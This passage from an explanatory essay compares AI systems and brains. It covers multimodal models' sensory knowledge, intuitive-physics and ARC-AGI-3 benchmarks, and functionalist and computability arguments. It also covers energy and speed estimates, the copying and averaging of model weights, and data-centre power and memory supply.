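Training on images seemed to help more with qualities closely related to vision. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each quality correlated with vision in the human ratings. These correlations predicted about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Touch also improved, perhaps because people often see what they touch.

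This comparison can't isolate the effect of images, because OpenAI and Google disclose little about their models, and GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways. Those other differences may matter, since GPT-4's agreement with individual people also rose to about the human level on taste, which has almost no connection with vision in the ratings. The models date from 2023, but Xu and colleagues also tested the later DeepSeek-V3 and found results comparable to GPT-4's.

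The ratings measure what a model can report about human experience. A model that correctly gives "swing" a high score for the arms has learned something true about people, but the test doesn't measure whether it could control an arm.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

Blind people are a natural comparison, because they too must learn about sight from others. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) gave 17 people who were born blind or lost their sight early, and 17 sighted people, much the same task that Xu and colleagues gave the models. Participants rated 100 Dutch nouns on six senses from 0 to 5, again based on what people in general experience. The blind group gave vision an average of 4.09 and the sighted group 4.36, a difference small enough to be chance. The blind group rated touch higher than the sighted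 group did, at 3.35 against 2.74.

People born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). Marina Bedny, who led the research, concluded that conversation conveys this kind of understanding better than it conveys arbitrary facts, such as that marigolds are yellow.

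In a later experiment from the same laboratory, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various man-made objects were likely to have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 2025). Both groups gave a fairy tale book more colours than an instruction manual. Individual sighted people's answers correlated at 0.72 on average with those of a separate sighted group, and blind people's at 0.59. One blind participant reasoned that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant remembered the books at home.

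GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 with those of each group, and it also gave more colours to objects that are colourful for a purpose. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models trained on images. If Xu and colleagues are right, these results may not show what a model can learn from text alone.

Blind people's knowledge of colour also has gaps. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who lost their sight early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but the effect is weaker than in sighted people. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that a person blind from birth may know that red is closer to orange than to green and still be unable to match a shirt to a pair of trousers by colour.

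This evidence shows that people can learn a great deal about a sense they lack, but not that a learner could do without any senses at all. Blind people can still touch, hear and move, and the higher touch ratings suggest that they use other senses to compensate. No comparable group of people has learned language without a body.

### Predicting what objects will do

Much everyday physical knowledge is about what happens next. Psychologists test babies by showing them possible events and impossible ones, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and timing how long they look. Babies tend to look longer at events that break their expectations. Researchers have adapted the method for models that predict video by measuring how far a model's prediction of part of a clip differs from the actual footage. If the model has learned how objects behave, this error, which researchers call "surprise",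 should be larger for impossible events.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that Meta's video model V-JEPA did at least as well as people on IntPhys, an early test of this kind. The model had no body or built-in concept of an object, and learned by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a later, harder test, with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Its 1,416 clips cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and do not pass through one another. The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick obstacle. Rolling straight on is possible only on the clear path, so a model cannot succeed by learning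 that a certain movement is always impossible.

Three people judged each clip, and the researchers took the majority view. They also asked chatbots that accept video whether each clip was plausible, a question on which guessing would score 50%. They reported the best result from several runs, which favours the models.

| System | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
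| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.8% | 53.2% |

V-JEPA fell from near perfection to near chance when the scenes became more realistic, so whatever it had learned from video did not carry over. The scoring may also explain part of the drop. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that researchers who average the error over a whole clip cannot tell whether the model reacted to the impossible event or to something else in the scene. It proposes marking where and when the violation becomes visible and measuring the error only there. Measurement errors can also inflate a model's score. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that models can partly solve many video tests from superficial cues of appearance or motion.

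Babies see far less video than these models, so some researchers have tried training on what a child sees. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* cites work by Su and colleagues (2025), who used SAYCam, recordings from cameras worn by young children, and found limited performance on IntPhys 2. The title of *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) suggests one possible explanation. A child wearing a camera chooses where to look and what to knock over, whereas a model trained on the recording only receives the pictures. That explanation would fit the kitten experiment, but the model might also have failed because it needed more data than a few children can supply.

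All the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Their scores are evidence about those models but a poor guide to what a system without a body can ever learn.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning by trial

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how quickly such scores can go out of date. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to learn what actions do by trying them, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six early games, each with eight to ten levels, in which every new level introduced new rules. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, so facts memorised from the web are of little use. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

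In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the new benchmark's release, the foundation described its benchmarks as "easy for humans, hard for AI" and expected the new one to require new abilities, including exploration and finding goals. People could solve all of its worlds. The best AI score in March 2026 was about 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the foundation's later reports, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These later scores show that programs without bodies can learn by exploring, despite the low scores in March.

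The September figure comes from the standard setup the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with additional software OpenAI designed to manage which information the model has available. A score therefore depends on both the model and the software around it, and the difference between the two September figures does not show progress over time.

The result bears on the argument that intelligence needs the experience of acting and seeing what changes, because GPT-6 Astra got that experience entirely in software. But the games have little in common with handling objects. Nothing in them changes while the player thinks, and the player can restart a level after a mistake. The player also chooses each action from a short list, without having to control force or balance. Someone learning to carry a full cup upstairs has to correct each wobble in a fraction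 of a second and can't undo a spill.

### Touch, fine movement and unfamiliar objects

Models trained on text have learned rough geography, the typical colours of objects and much of what people report about their senses, so a system can learn something about the physical world from text. Some physical abilities may still require practice with a body. These experiments don't test that claim, because none required a system to move or feel anything.

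Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' poor results on bodily actions. People may seldom describe movements in words, or knowledge of movement may depend on making movements. If the first is right, better records would help, such as measurements of the forces in a person's fingers as the person opens a jar. If the second is right, even perfect records would leave out some of that knowledge. Training a model on such measurements and then letting it control a hand it had never used would help show which explanation is right.

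Touch raises a similar problem. A program can learn from text that people experience velvet mainly by touch, but telling velvet from satin in the dark requires a sensor and some experience of what its signals mean. The drop in scores between the two IntPhys tests is a reason to doubt that success on familiar scenes will carry over to unfamiliar objects. A person who doesn't know whether a box is heavy can push it. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that programs can now learn from such experiments in a simple artificial world, and robot trials can test whether they also do so with real boxes.

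Even where text is enough, learning from it may be slower than learning from direct experience, as when a child learns what a flower smells like by smelling one. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the text used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would take a person 20,000 years to read.

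## What the material changes: computability, energy and speed

The last section compared programs running on digital chips with people, who think with living tissue. Whether another material could do everything a brain does depends first on whether the brain's activity is computable, and then on how much energy and time the computing takes.

### Putnam and the octopus

In the 1960s many philosophers held that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, so that pain, for example, would be a particular physical and chemical condition of the brain. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, pointed out how much this theory requires. The same condition would have to occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. A single shared state with different chemistry in two species, such as hunger, would be enough to refute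 the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument like this:

1. Some kinds of mental state can occur in several different kinds of physical system.
2. If so, they are not identical to any one kind of physical state.
3. Therefore some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one kind of physical state.

The first premise is multiple realisability. Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, which means that its causes and effects make it pain. Similarly, anything that catches mice in the right way is a mousetrap, whether it is wood or plastic. Putnam described an organism by a table that gives the probability of each next state and each action for each combination of internal state and sensory input. Two systems with the same table have the same functional organisation, whatever their material.

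The octopus is limited evidence for thinking machines because octopuses and people both think with nerve cells. Comparing them supports the view that different wiring can produce the same mental state, but it doesn't test a different material. Putnam also acknowledged that octopuses and mammals had separately evolved almost identical eyes, so they might also have evolved the same basis for pain.

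The philosopher David Lewis replied that pain could be one brain state in people and another in molluscs. Similarly, temperature is the average energy of the molecules' motion in a gas but something else in a plasma. His reply preserves a version of the brain-state theory, but it gives no reason to exclude machines, since pain in a machine could be a third state.

Closer To Truth's *Putnam's Machine Functionalism* quotes Putnam's line, "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter". The claim is true only if Swiss cheese could have the right organisation, and it almost certainly couldn't. Multiple realisability allows more than one suitable material without implying that every material is suitable.

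### From Turing machines to brains

Computability theory gives a more precise reason to think that a brain's abilities could exist in another material. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads a tape one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other such machine by reading that machine's table from its own tape, much as a computer runs a program.

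The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. John Searle thought it followed trivially that a digital computer can simulate a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* rejects this inference, because Turing and the logician Alonzo Church were discussing people who calculate, and their arguments don't support any claim about physical systems in general.

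A physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, associated with the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, would support Searle's conclusion. It holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. Whether this is true depends on the laws of physics and remains unknown. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a standard equation could behave in a way no Turing machine can reproduce, but nobody knows whether the necessary starting conditions can occur in nature. True randomness might be another exception.

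The argument for building a mind in another material needs only part of the physical thesis:

1. The brain's relevant behaviour, meaning the way its inputs and present state lead to its actions and next state, is computable to the accuracy that matters.
2. A universal machine with enough time and memory can carry out any computation.
3. Therefore any material from which someone can build such a machine can reproduce that behaviour.

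It is uncertain whether a digital computer could reproduce the behaviour of a brain. Voltages in a neuron vary continuously, while a digital computer works with separate values, so a simulation will never match a brain exactly. But the brain works despite constant random disturbances. A simulation with errors smaller than those disturbances might not predict what a particular person will do, yet it could still behave as a person would. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding depends on an uncomputable process, but nobody has identified such a process in the brain.

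"Enough time and memory" can be an enormous amount. If reproducing one second of brain activity took 10¹⁵ operations, a person doing one operation a second with a pencil would need about 32 million years. Computer scientists have proposed an extended thesis about efficiency, which holds that if a device solves a problem in T steps, a Turing machine needs at most about Tᵏ steps, where k is a fixed number for that problem. If k is 2, a problem that takes the device a million steps could take a Turing machine up to about a trillion. Quantum computers may be an exception to this thesis.

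### Jaeger on organisms and their goals

Johannes Jaeger, of the University of Vienna's philosophy department, doubts that any program could have general intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues from the fact that organisms make themselves. A cell's enzymes help build its membranes and proteins, and the membranes maintain the conditions in which new proteins fold into working enzymes. A cell that stops doing this dies, so it has a goal that nobody gave it. A program's goals come from people, even one as broad as completing any piece of text.

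Jaeger lists seven abilities that he considers essential to general intelligence. He thinks programs can reason, solve problems and learn in some ways, but cannot have common sense, set their own goals, handle ambiguous situations or create new ways to represent what they know. Programs operate in what he calls a "small world", where somebody has already defined every possible problem, while organisms live in a "large world" and must first work out what the problem is. He argues that an algorithm cannot do this because it would need a defined set of possibilities to search, and defining that set already requires deciding what is relevant.

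Jaeger objects to the separation of software from hardware in today's computers, rather than to silicon itself. He writes that living matter differs from other matter in its organisation, not its composition. He predicts that AGI, if it ever comes, will come from a biological laboratory, but a non-living material that built and repaired itself might meet his requirements.

He also grants that a computer can imitate self-producing systems, though he thinks the imitation must be incomplete. If it leaves out something that affects behaviour, even the best simulation should fail at some task, but he names no such task. His simplest example is a bacterium that tells food from poison through a chemical mechanism, which a program can copy. Natural selection settled what was relevant by eliminating bacteria that responded to the wrong chemicals. Training does something similar for a neural network,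 although people choose the target.

If the simulation lacks only authentic goals, it could still do intellectual work. An employee can carry out a manager's assignments intelligently without having chosen them. The ARC-AGI-3 games also suggest that software can discover a goal, since players receive no instructions. Jaeger could fairly reply that those games are small worlds, with a few possible actions and a goal fixed by a designer. His argument is strongest against definitions of general intelligence that require a system to have its own purposes, and most definitions of AGI do not require this.

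### Thagard on energy

Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist, objects that the Turing machine model omits energy. He argues that real information processing depends on energy, and energy depends on the material, so information processing depends on the material. Substrate independence would then be false as a general claim. He admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C.

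Thagard is right to reject substrate independence if it means that the material makes no difference to energy use or speed. But his argument does not refute the claim that different materials can support the same capacities. Petrol and electric cars use different sources of energy and can still make the same journey.

Some of Thagard's best evidence comes from neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of the brain. Their artificial neurons send signals only when needed, and mostly to neighbours. In early experiments, these chips used less energy than ordinary ones. But both kinds are made of silicon, so the saving came from organising the same material differently. It is therefore weak evidence about how silicon compares with living cells.

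Thagard also criticises a thought experiment by David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with silicon parts one at a time without changing the person's behaviour. He points out that the parts would be too big, have different timing and need a different energy supply. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik mechanical heart in a person in 1982, and decades later artificial hearts still served only as temporary replacements. The problems with silicon parts are serious obstacles to operating on a living brain, but they matter much less to an engineer building a new system.

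Thagard cites a 2020 estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, 25 million times the brain's roughly 20 watts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $50,000 an hour. Few employers would pay that for one worker, but supplying that much power is possible, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rented computing capacity drew nearly four times as much at the end of 2025.

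Energy and speed can still limit what a system can do in practice. An animal that takes too long to recognise a predator gets eaten, and a walking robot cannot carry a computer that draws half a gigawatt. Thagard himself accepts that AI remains possible and says that whether machines can reproduce human thought needs investigation.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for one part of computing. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Jared Kaplan discussed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), is that erasing a bit of information always uses at least a certain amount of energy:

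E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature (300 K), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Erasing a bit takes it from either of two possible states to a known one. This reduces the disorder of the memory, so the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear elsewhere, as heat. Ordinary logic operations lose information too. When an "and" operation outputs 0, for example, its inputs could have been any of three pairs.

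The limit applies to erasing information, not to computing as such. A machine that kept enough information to reverse every step could in principle use less energy per step, but it would need somewhere to store that information. The limit does not restrict speed, and it is the same for silicon and living cells at the same temperature, so it favours neither.

At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation in the brain erased at least one bit, this would also be a very loose upper limit on the number of operations it could do each second.

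### What 20 watts buys

The brain's efficiency depends on how much computing it does, which nobody has measured. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOPs per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating this. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. Another scales up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can roughly imitate, such as the retina.

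A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. The brain has about 86 billion neurons with perhaps 10,000 connections each, or nearly 10¹⁵ in total. If each connection carried one signal a second and each signal took one operation to reproduce, reproducing them all would take nearly 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. If each signal took a hundred operations, it would take nearly 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on this.

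A current AI chip can serve for comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports a power rating of 2,300 watts for NVIDIA's Rubin chip. Its rated speed depends on how many bits represent each number. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second with 16-bit numbers and 5 × 10¹⁶ with 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, one operation takes

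2,300 ÷ (4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, each operation uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which makes the brain about 29 times as efficient. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

| Computing needed to match the brain | Chip power, 16-bit | Brain's advantage, 16-bit | Chip power, 4-bit | Brain's advantage, 4-bit |
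|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOPs per second | 6 W | None | 0.5 W | None |
| 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second | 575 W | 29 times | 46 W | 2.3 times |
| 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second | 57,500 W | 2,900 times | 4,600 W | 230 times |

The brain's advantage therefore ranges from nothing to nearly three thousandfold. With the lowest estimate, the chip is about 3.5 times more efficient than the brain at 16 bits, though nobody knows what precision would be enough to match a brain. The brain may be vastly more efficient than a computer, as is often said, but that claim assumes one of the higher estimates or compares the brain with an inefficient program.

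Even a 16-bit operation on this chip uses about 200 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but chips are still far from any thermodynamic limit.

The table also leaves out some energy use, and real programs rarely reach a chip's rated speed. NVIDIA has published plans for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, which is 2,500 watts per chip, slightly more than the chip's own rating. A brain's 20 watts don't include the power used by the body that keeps it alive, and neurons in a dish need powered laboratory equipment.

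Memory may matter more than arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step. The planned site has 12,000 terabytes of fast memory, or about 0.3 terabytes per chip. Storing Izhikevich's connection strengths there would take about 33,000 chips, while performing 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second would take only a quarter of one chip. At 2,500 watts each, those 33,000 chips would draw about 83 megawatts, a sixth of Thagard's half gigawatt. But an AI need not copy every connection in a brain.

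Learning takes additional computation and energy. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A human brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, including everything it does besides learning.

### Why a faster clock does not mean faster thought

A busy neuron fires about 100 times a second, and many neurons fire far less often. A transistor can switch in a few trillionths of a second. Processors run more slowly, at around two billion cycles a second, because a signal has to pass through many transistors in each cycle. That is still about 20 million times the busy neuron's firing rate.

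Signals also travel faster in electronics. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at roughly 100 metres a second and thin fibres at about one, while a copper cable carries them at around 200,000 kilometres a second. A fast nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. An electrical signal could travel 300 kilometres in that time, which matters for systems whose parts are far apart.

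The brain's neurons are slow, but billions of them work at once, so how fast a chip could run an equivalent program depends on the total number of operations, not on how quickly each one happens. A mind on chips therefore wouldn't necessarily think 20 million times as fast as a person. At its rated 16-bit speed, a Rubin chip would run a program that needs 10¹⁵ FLOPs for each second of human thought at four times human speed. If the program needed 10¹³ FLOPs, the chip would run it at 400 times human speed, and if it needed 10¹⁷, at a twenty-fifth of human speed.

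Moving data can slow the chip much further. Suppose a language model with 200 billion weights, each stored in one byte, is answering one user. Producing a fragment of text takes about 400 billion FLOPs, or about 23 microseconds at the chip's rated 8-bit speed of 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per second. But the chip must also read all 200 gigabytes of weights from memory. At the 22.2 terabytes a second that Tom's Hardware reports, this takes about 9 milliseconds, some 400 times as long as the arithmetic. The user therefore gets at most about 110 fragments a second, unless the program uses a method that produces several at once. Serving many users together makes better use of the chip, because one reading of the weights can serve all of them, but it doesn't speed up any single answer.

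Adding chips speeds up work that can be divided among them, but it helps less when each step needs the result of the one before, as in a long proof. The brain faces the same constraint. People can recognise a familiar object in a few tenths of a second, which leaves time for only a few dozen neuron firings in a row, so the brain must do most of the work in parallel.

Digital systems have an advantage in speed because engineers can build faster chips, whereas a neuron's chemistry limits how fast it can fire. How much this helps depends on the task. If a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for cells to grow, a system that thinks a thousand times as fast will still need slightly more than half the original time.

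## Digital machines: copying, editing and the supply of power and chips

Besides speed, digital machines have the advantage over brains that a program can be moved from one machine to another and continue running. Chip designers fix a list of basic operations, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, and every chip that supports the list carries them out with the same results. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) describes this list, the instruction set, as the boundary between software and hardware. Engineers can change a chip's size, speed or internal design without changing the programs that run on it.

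A trained model consists of a file of weights and a program that uses them. An operator can copy the file without error and keep a backup in another country. The operator can also pause a model in the middle of a task by saving its working data, then resume from the same point a year later. Editing means changing numbers in the file, usually through more training, and the operator can undo a bad edit by loading the old file. It is harder to know which numbers to change, because the weights have no labels showing what each one does.

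Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, used four copies of a model with 32 billion weights while training it to write database queries. They shut down a copy at step 20 and again at step 40. The other copies took over the work, the missing copy came back a few steps later with up-to-date weights, and training continued as usual.

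Two copies with identical weights can still give slightly different answers, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

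### Many copies that learn together

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argues that copying also makes learning faster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, points out that thousands of identical copies can study different data and then average the changes they want to make to their weights. With N copies, each weight changes like this:

w ← w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_N) / N

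Suppose a weight is 0.50. Training on one copy's data would raise it by 0.04 and training on another's by 0.02, so both copies raise it by the average, to 0.53. If the copies start out identical and each takes one training step on the same amount of data, the result is the same as if a single copy had taken one step on all the data. If they take many steps before averaging, their weights diverge and the match is only approximate, which is a problem for training across distant sites. Hinton says this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

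*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an opinion piece on the Korean news site OhmyNews, objects that chatbots don't learn while they serve customers. Their weights stay fixed, and they seem to remember a conversation only because software feeds the earlier text back to them. The piece also raises the question of what happens when one copy's data would increase a weight and another's would decrease it.

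Averaging deals with the second objection because opposing changes partly cancel, as they do in ordinary training when examples disagree. The first objection applies to most chatbots in service, but developers do pool learning during training. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, many copies of the model try tasks, a separate group of chips computes one update from all the attempts, and every copy receives the new weights. Hao and colleagues built their software for this purpose.

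### Immortal and mortal computation

Hinton calls digital computation "immortal" because the weights can outlive any particular machine, as long as someone keeps a copy of the file and a machine that can run it. "Mortal" computation depends on the peculiarities of one device, and "it dies with the hardware", as Hinton wrote in a 2022 paper quoted by Kleiner.

According to Hinton, the price of immortality is high energy use and precise manufacturing. A digital chip treats every voltage as either 0 or 1, and the two must be far enough apart that small differences between transistors never turn one into the other. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers this way takes a large number of transistors, and each switch uses energy. An analog circuit can multiply with a single component. The current through the component is the voltage V multiplied by its conductance G, a measure of how easily current flows,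 and the currents from several components add up:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

This is the weighted sum that an artificial neuron needs. However, no factory can make the components exactly alike. If the intended conductance is 0.50, one chip may have 0.46 and another 0.55. A chip that learns in place can adjust to its own components, but its settings may work badly on another chip, because small errors in billions of components add up over many layers.

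Training such a chip is also difficult, because backpropagation needs an accurate description of the network, which nobody has for a chip full of unmeasured irregularities. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm avoids this problem by having each layer adjust its own weights to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) develops the idea and suggests using it on analog and brain-inspired chips. But Hinton concedes that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware, so the energy saving remains unproven for large models.

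Whether a mortal computer's software could in principle run on other hardware depends on how mortality is defined. *Mortal Computation* (2023) defines a mortal computer as one whose software and hardware are designed together, so that the software means nothing without the hardware. Kleiner's weaker definition is that a mortal computation is an ordinary one that no outside programmer knows in full. An engineer could then in principle measure every component and simulate the device on a digital computer, but would lose the energy saving. Hinton's argument needs only this weaker definition.

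### Sending a model and explaining in words

A mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only by teaching, as when a younger machine learns to imitate an older one's outputs. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process". People teach one another largely through speech. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that speech carries about 39 bits a second in many languages. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that this rate is the information in a syllable multiplied by the number of syllables a second. In the 17 languages studied, a syllable carries between 5 bits (equivalent to a choice among 32 possible syllables) and 8 bits (a choice among 256).

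A model with one trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A network link that carries 400 gigabits a second would send it in

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 40 seconds.

At the speed of speech, the same number of bits would take

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 39 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,000 years.

Real transfers can be faster than 40 seconds because data centres use many links at once. Hao and colleagues sent Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, to four running copies in 7.5 seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports 1.3 seconds for models up to that size, at one byte per weight on the receiving chips. A standard transfer sends the whole model to every chip, which then discards the parts it doesn't need. Hao and colleagues sent each chip only its own part, and on a smaller model this and other improvements cut the time from 65 seconds to 3.5.

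The comparison with speech exaggerates the difference, because a model's weights take up more bits than the information they store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this storage capacity by training small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn and so can only be memorised. As the amount of data increased, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. If the same holds for a model with a trillion weights, it can memorise at most about 3.6 trillion bits, which would take about 2,900 years to speak. This is a rough estimate, because the largest models in the study had only 1.5 billion weights.

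File size also depends on the storage format. Kimi K3, a later model, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format (LMSYS, 2026). They would fill about 1.4 terabytes, less than the roughly 2 terabytes that Kimi K2's trillion weights take up at two bytes each.

Teachers also don't need to transmit everything they know. It takes two seconds to tell a colleague that a bridge is closed, and she can work out that the bus will be late. A lecturer can reach thousands of people at once. The digital advantage is greatest for skills, because copying a model's file copies all its skills, while a pianist can't pass on her technique to a student through words alone.

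### Power, memory and factories

Copying a model takes seconds, but each running copy needs chips, 32 of them in the Kimi K2 test. NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip holds up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*). A 2-terabyte model would therefore need at least seven Rubin chips just to hold its weights.

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 followed at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. These figures exclude cooling and other overheads, which typically add at least a fifth. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates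 to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

A site with New Carlisle's power could run about 415,000 Rubin chips if it used only those, at the 2,500 watts per chip in NVIDIA's published plans. Those chips could hold about 59,000 copies of a trillion-weight model, each able to serve many users at once.

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft plans a 2.263-gigawatt site in Wisconsin for 2028, and Quartz reports that OpenAI's Stargate programme has a planned capacity of about seven gigawatts. Power stations and transmission lines often take longer to build than data centres, so some operators have installed gas turbines on site.

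Memory is also scarce. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit DRAM memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, as Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. Global DRAM revenue rose by 369% in a year while shipments grew by only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This is partly because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked layers. According to Sharma, each bit of it uses factory capacity that could have produced about three bits of ordinary memory.

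Gerry Chen, who heads the memory company Team Group, expects memory supply to catch up with demand no earlier than the second half of 2028. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, when one of its new plants, costing $13 billion, is due to open, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. Both companies profit from high prices, and their forecasts could prove too gloomy. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, points to a risk of future overcapacity. For now, AI companies are outbidding other buyers, so the shortage hurts phone and laptop makers more than it hurts AI.

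Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the memory market. Production of the most advanced processors is even more concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes the main AI chips of NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, mostly in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. This concentration makes rules based on counting chips easier to enforce, but it also means a war or an earthquake could cut off the supply of new chips for every leading AI company at once.

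Existing chips would keep working for a while, but they break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed roughly 78% of them to hardware. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant work by engineers. But software can't replace a burnt-out chip or repair a leaking cooling pipe. Without technicians, or robots able to do their work, a model could remain stored as a file while the number of machines able to run it shrank.

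### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips save energy by sending signals only when needed, and also by keeping memory next to the circuits that compute, so that data has less far to travel. In a common design, an artificial neuron keeps a running total v, which leaks away slowly and rises with each incoming pulse:

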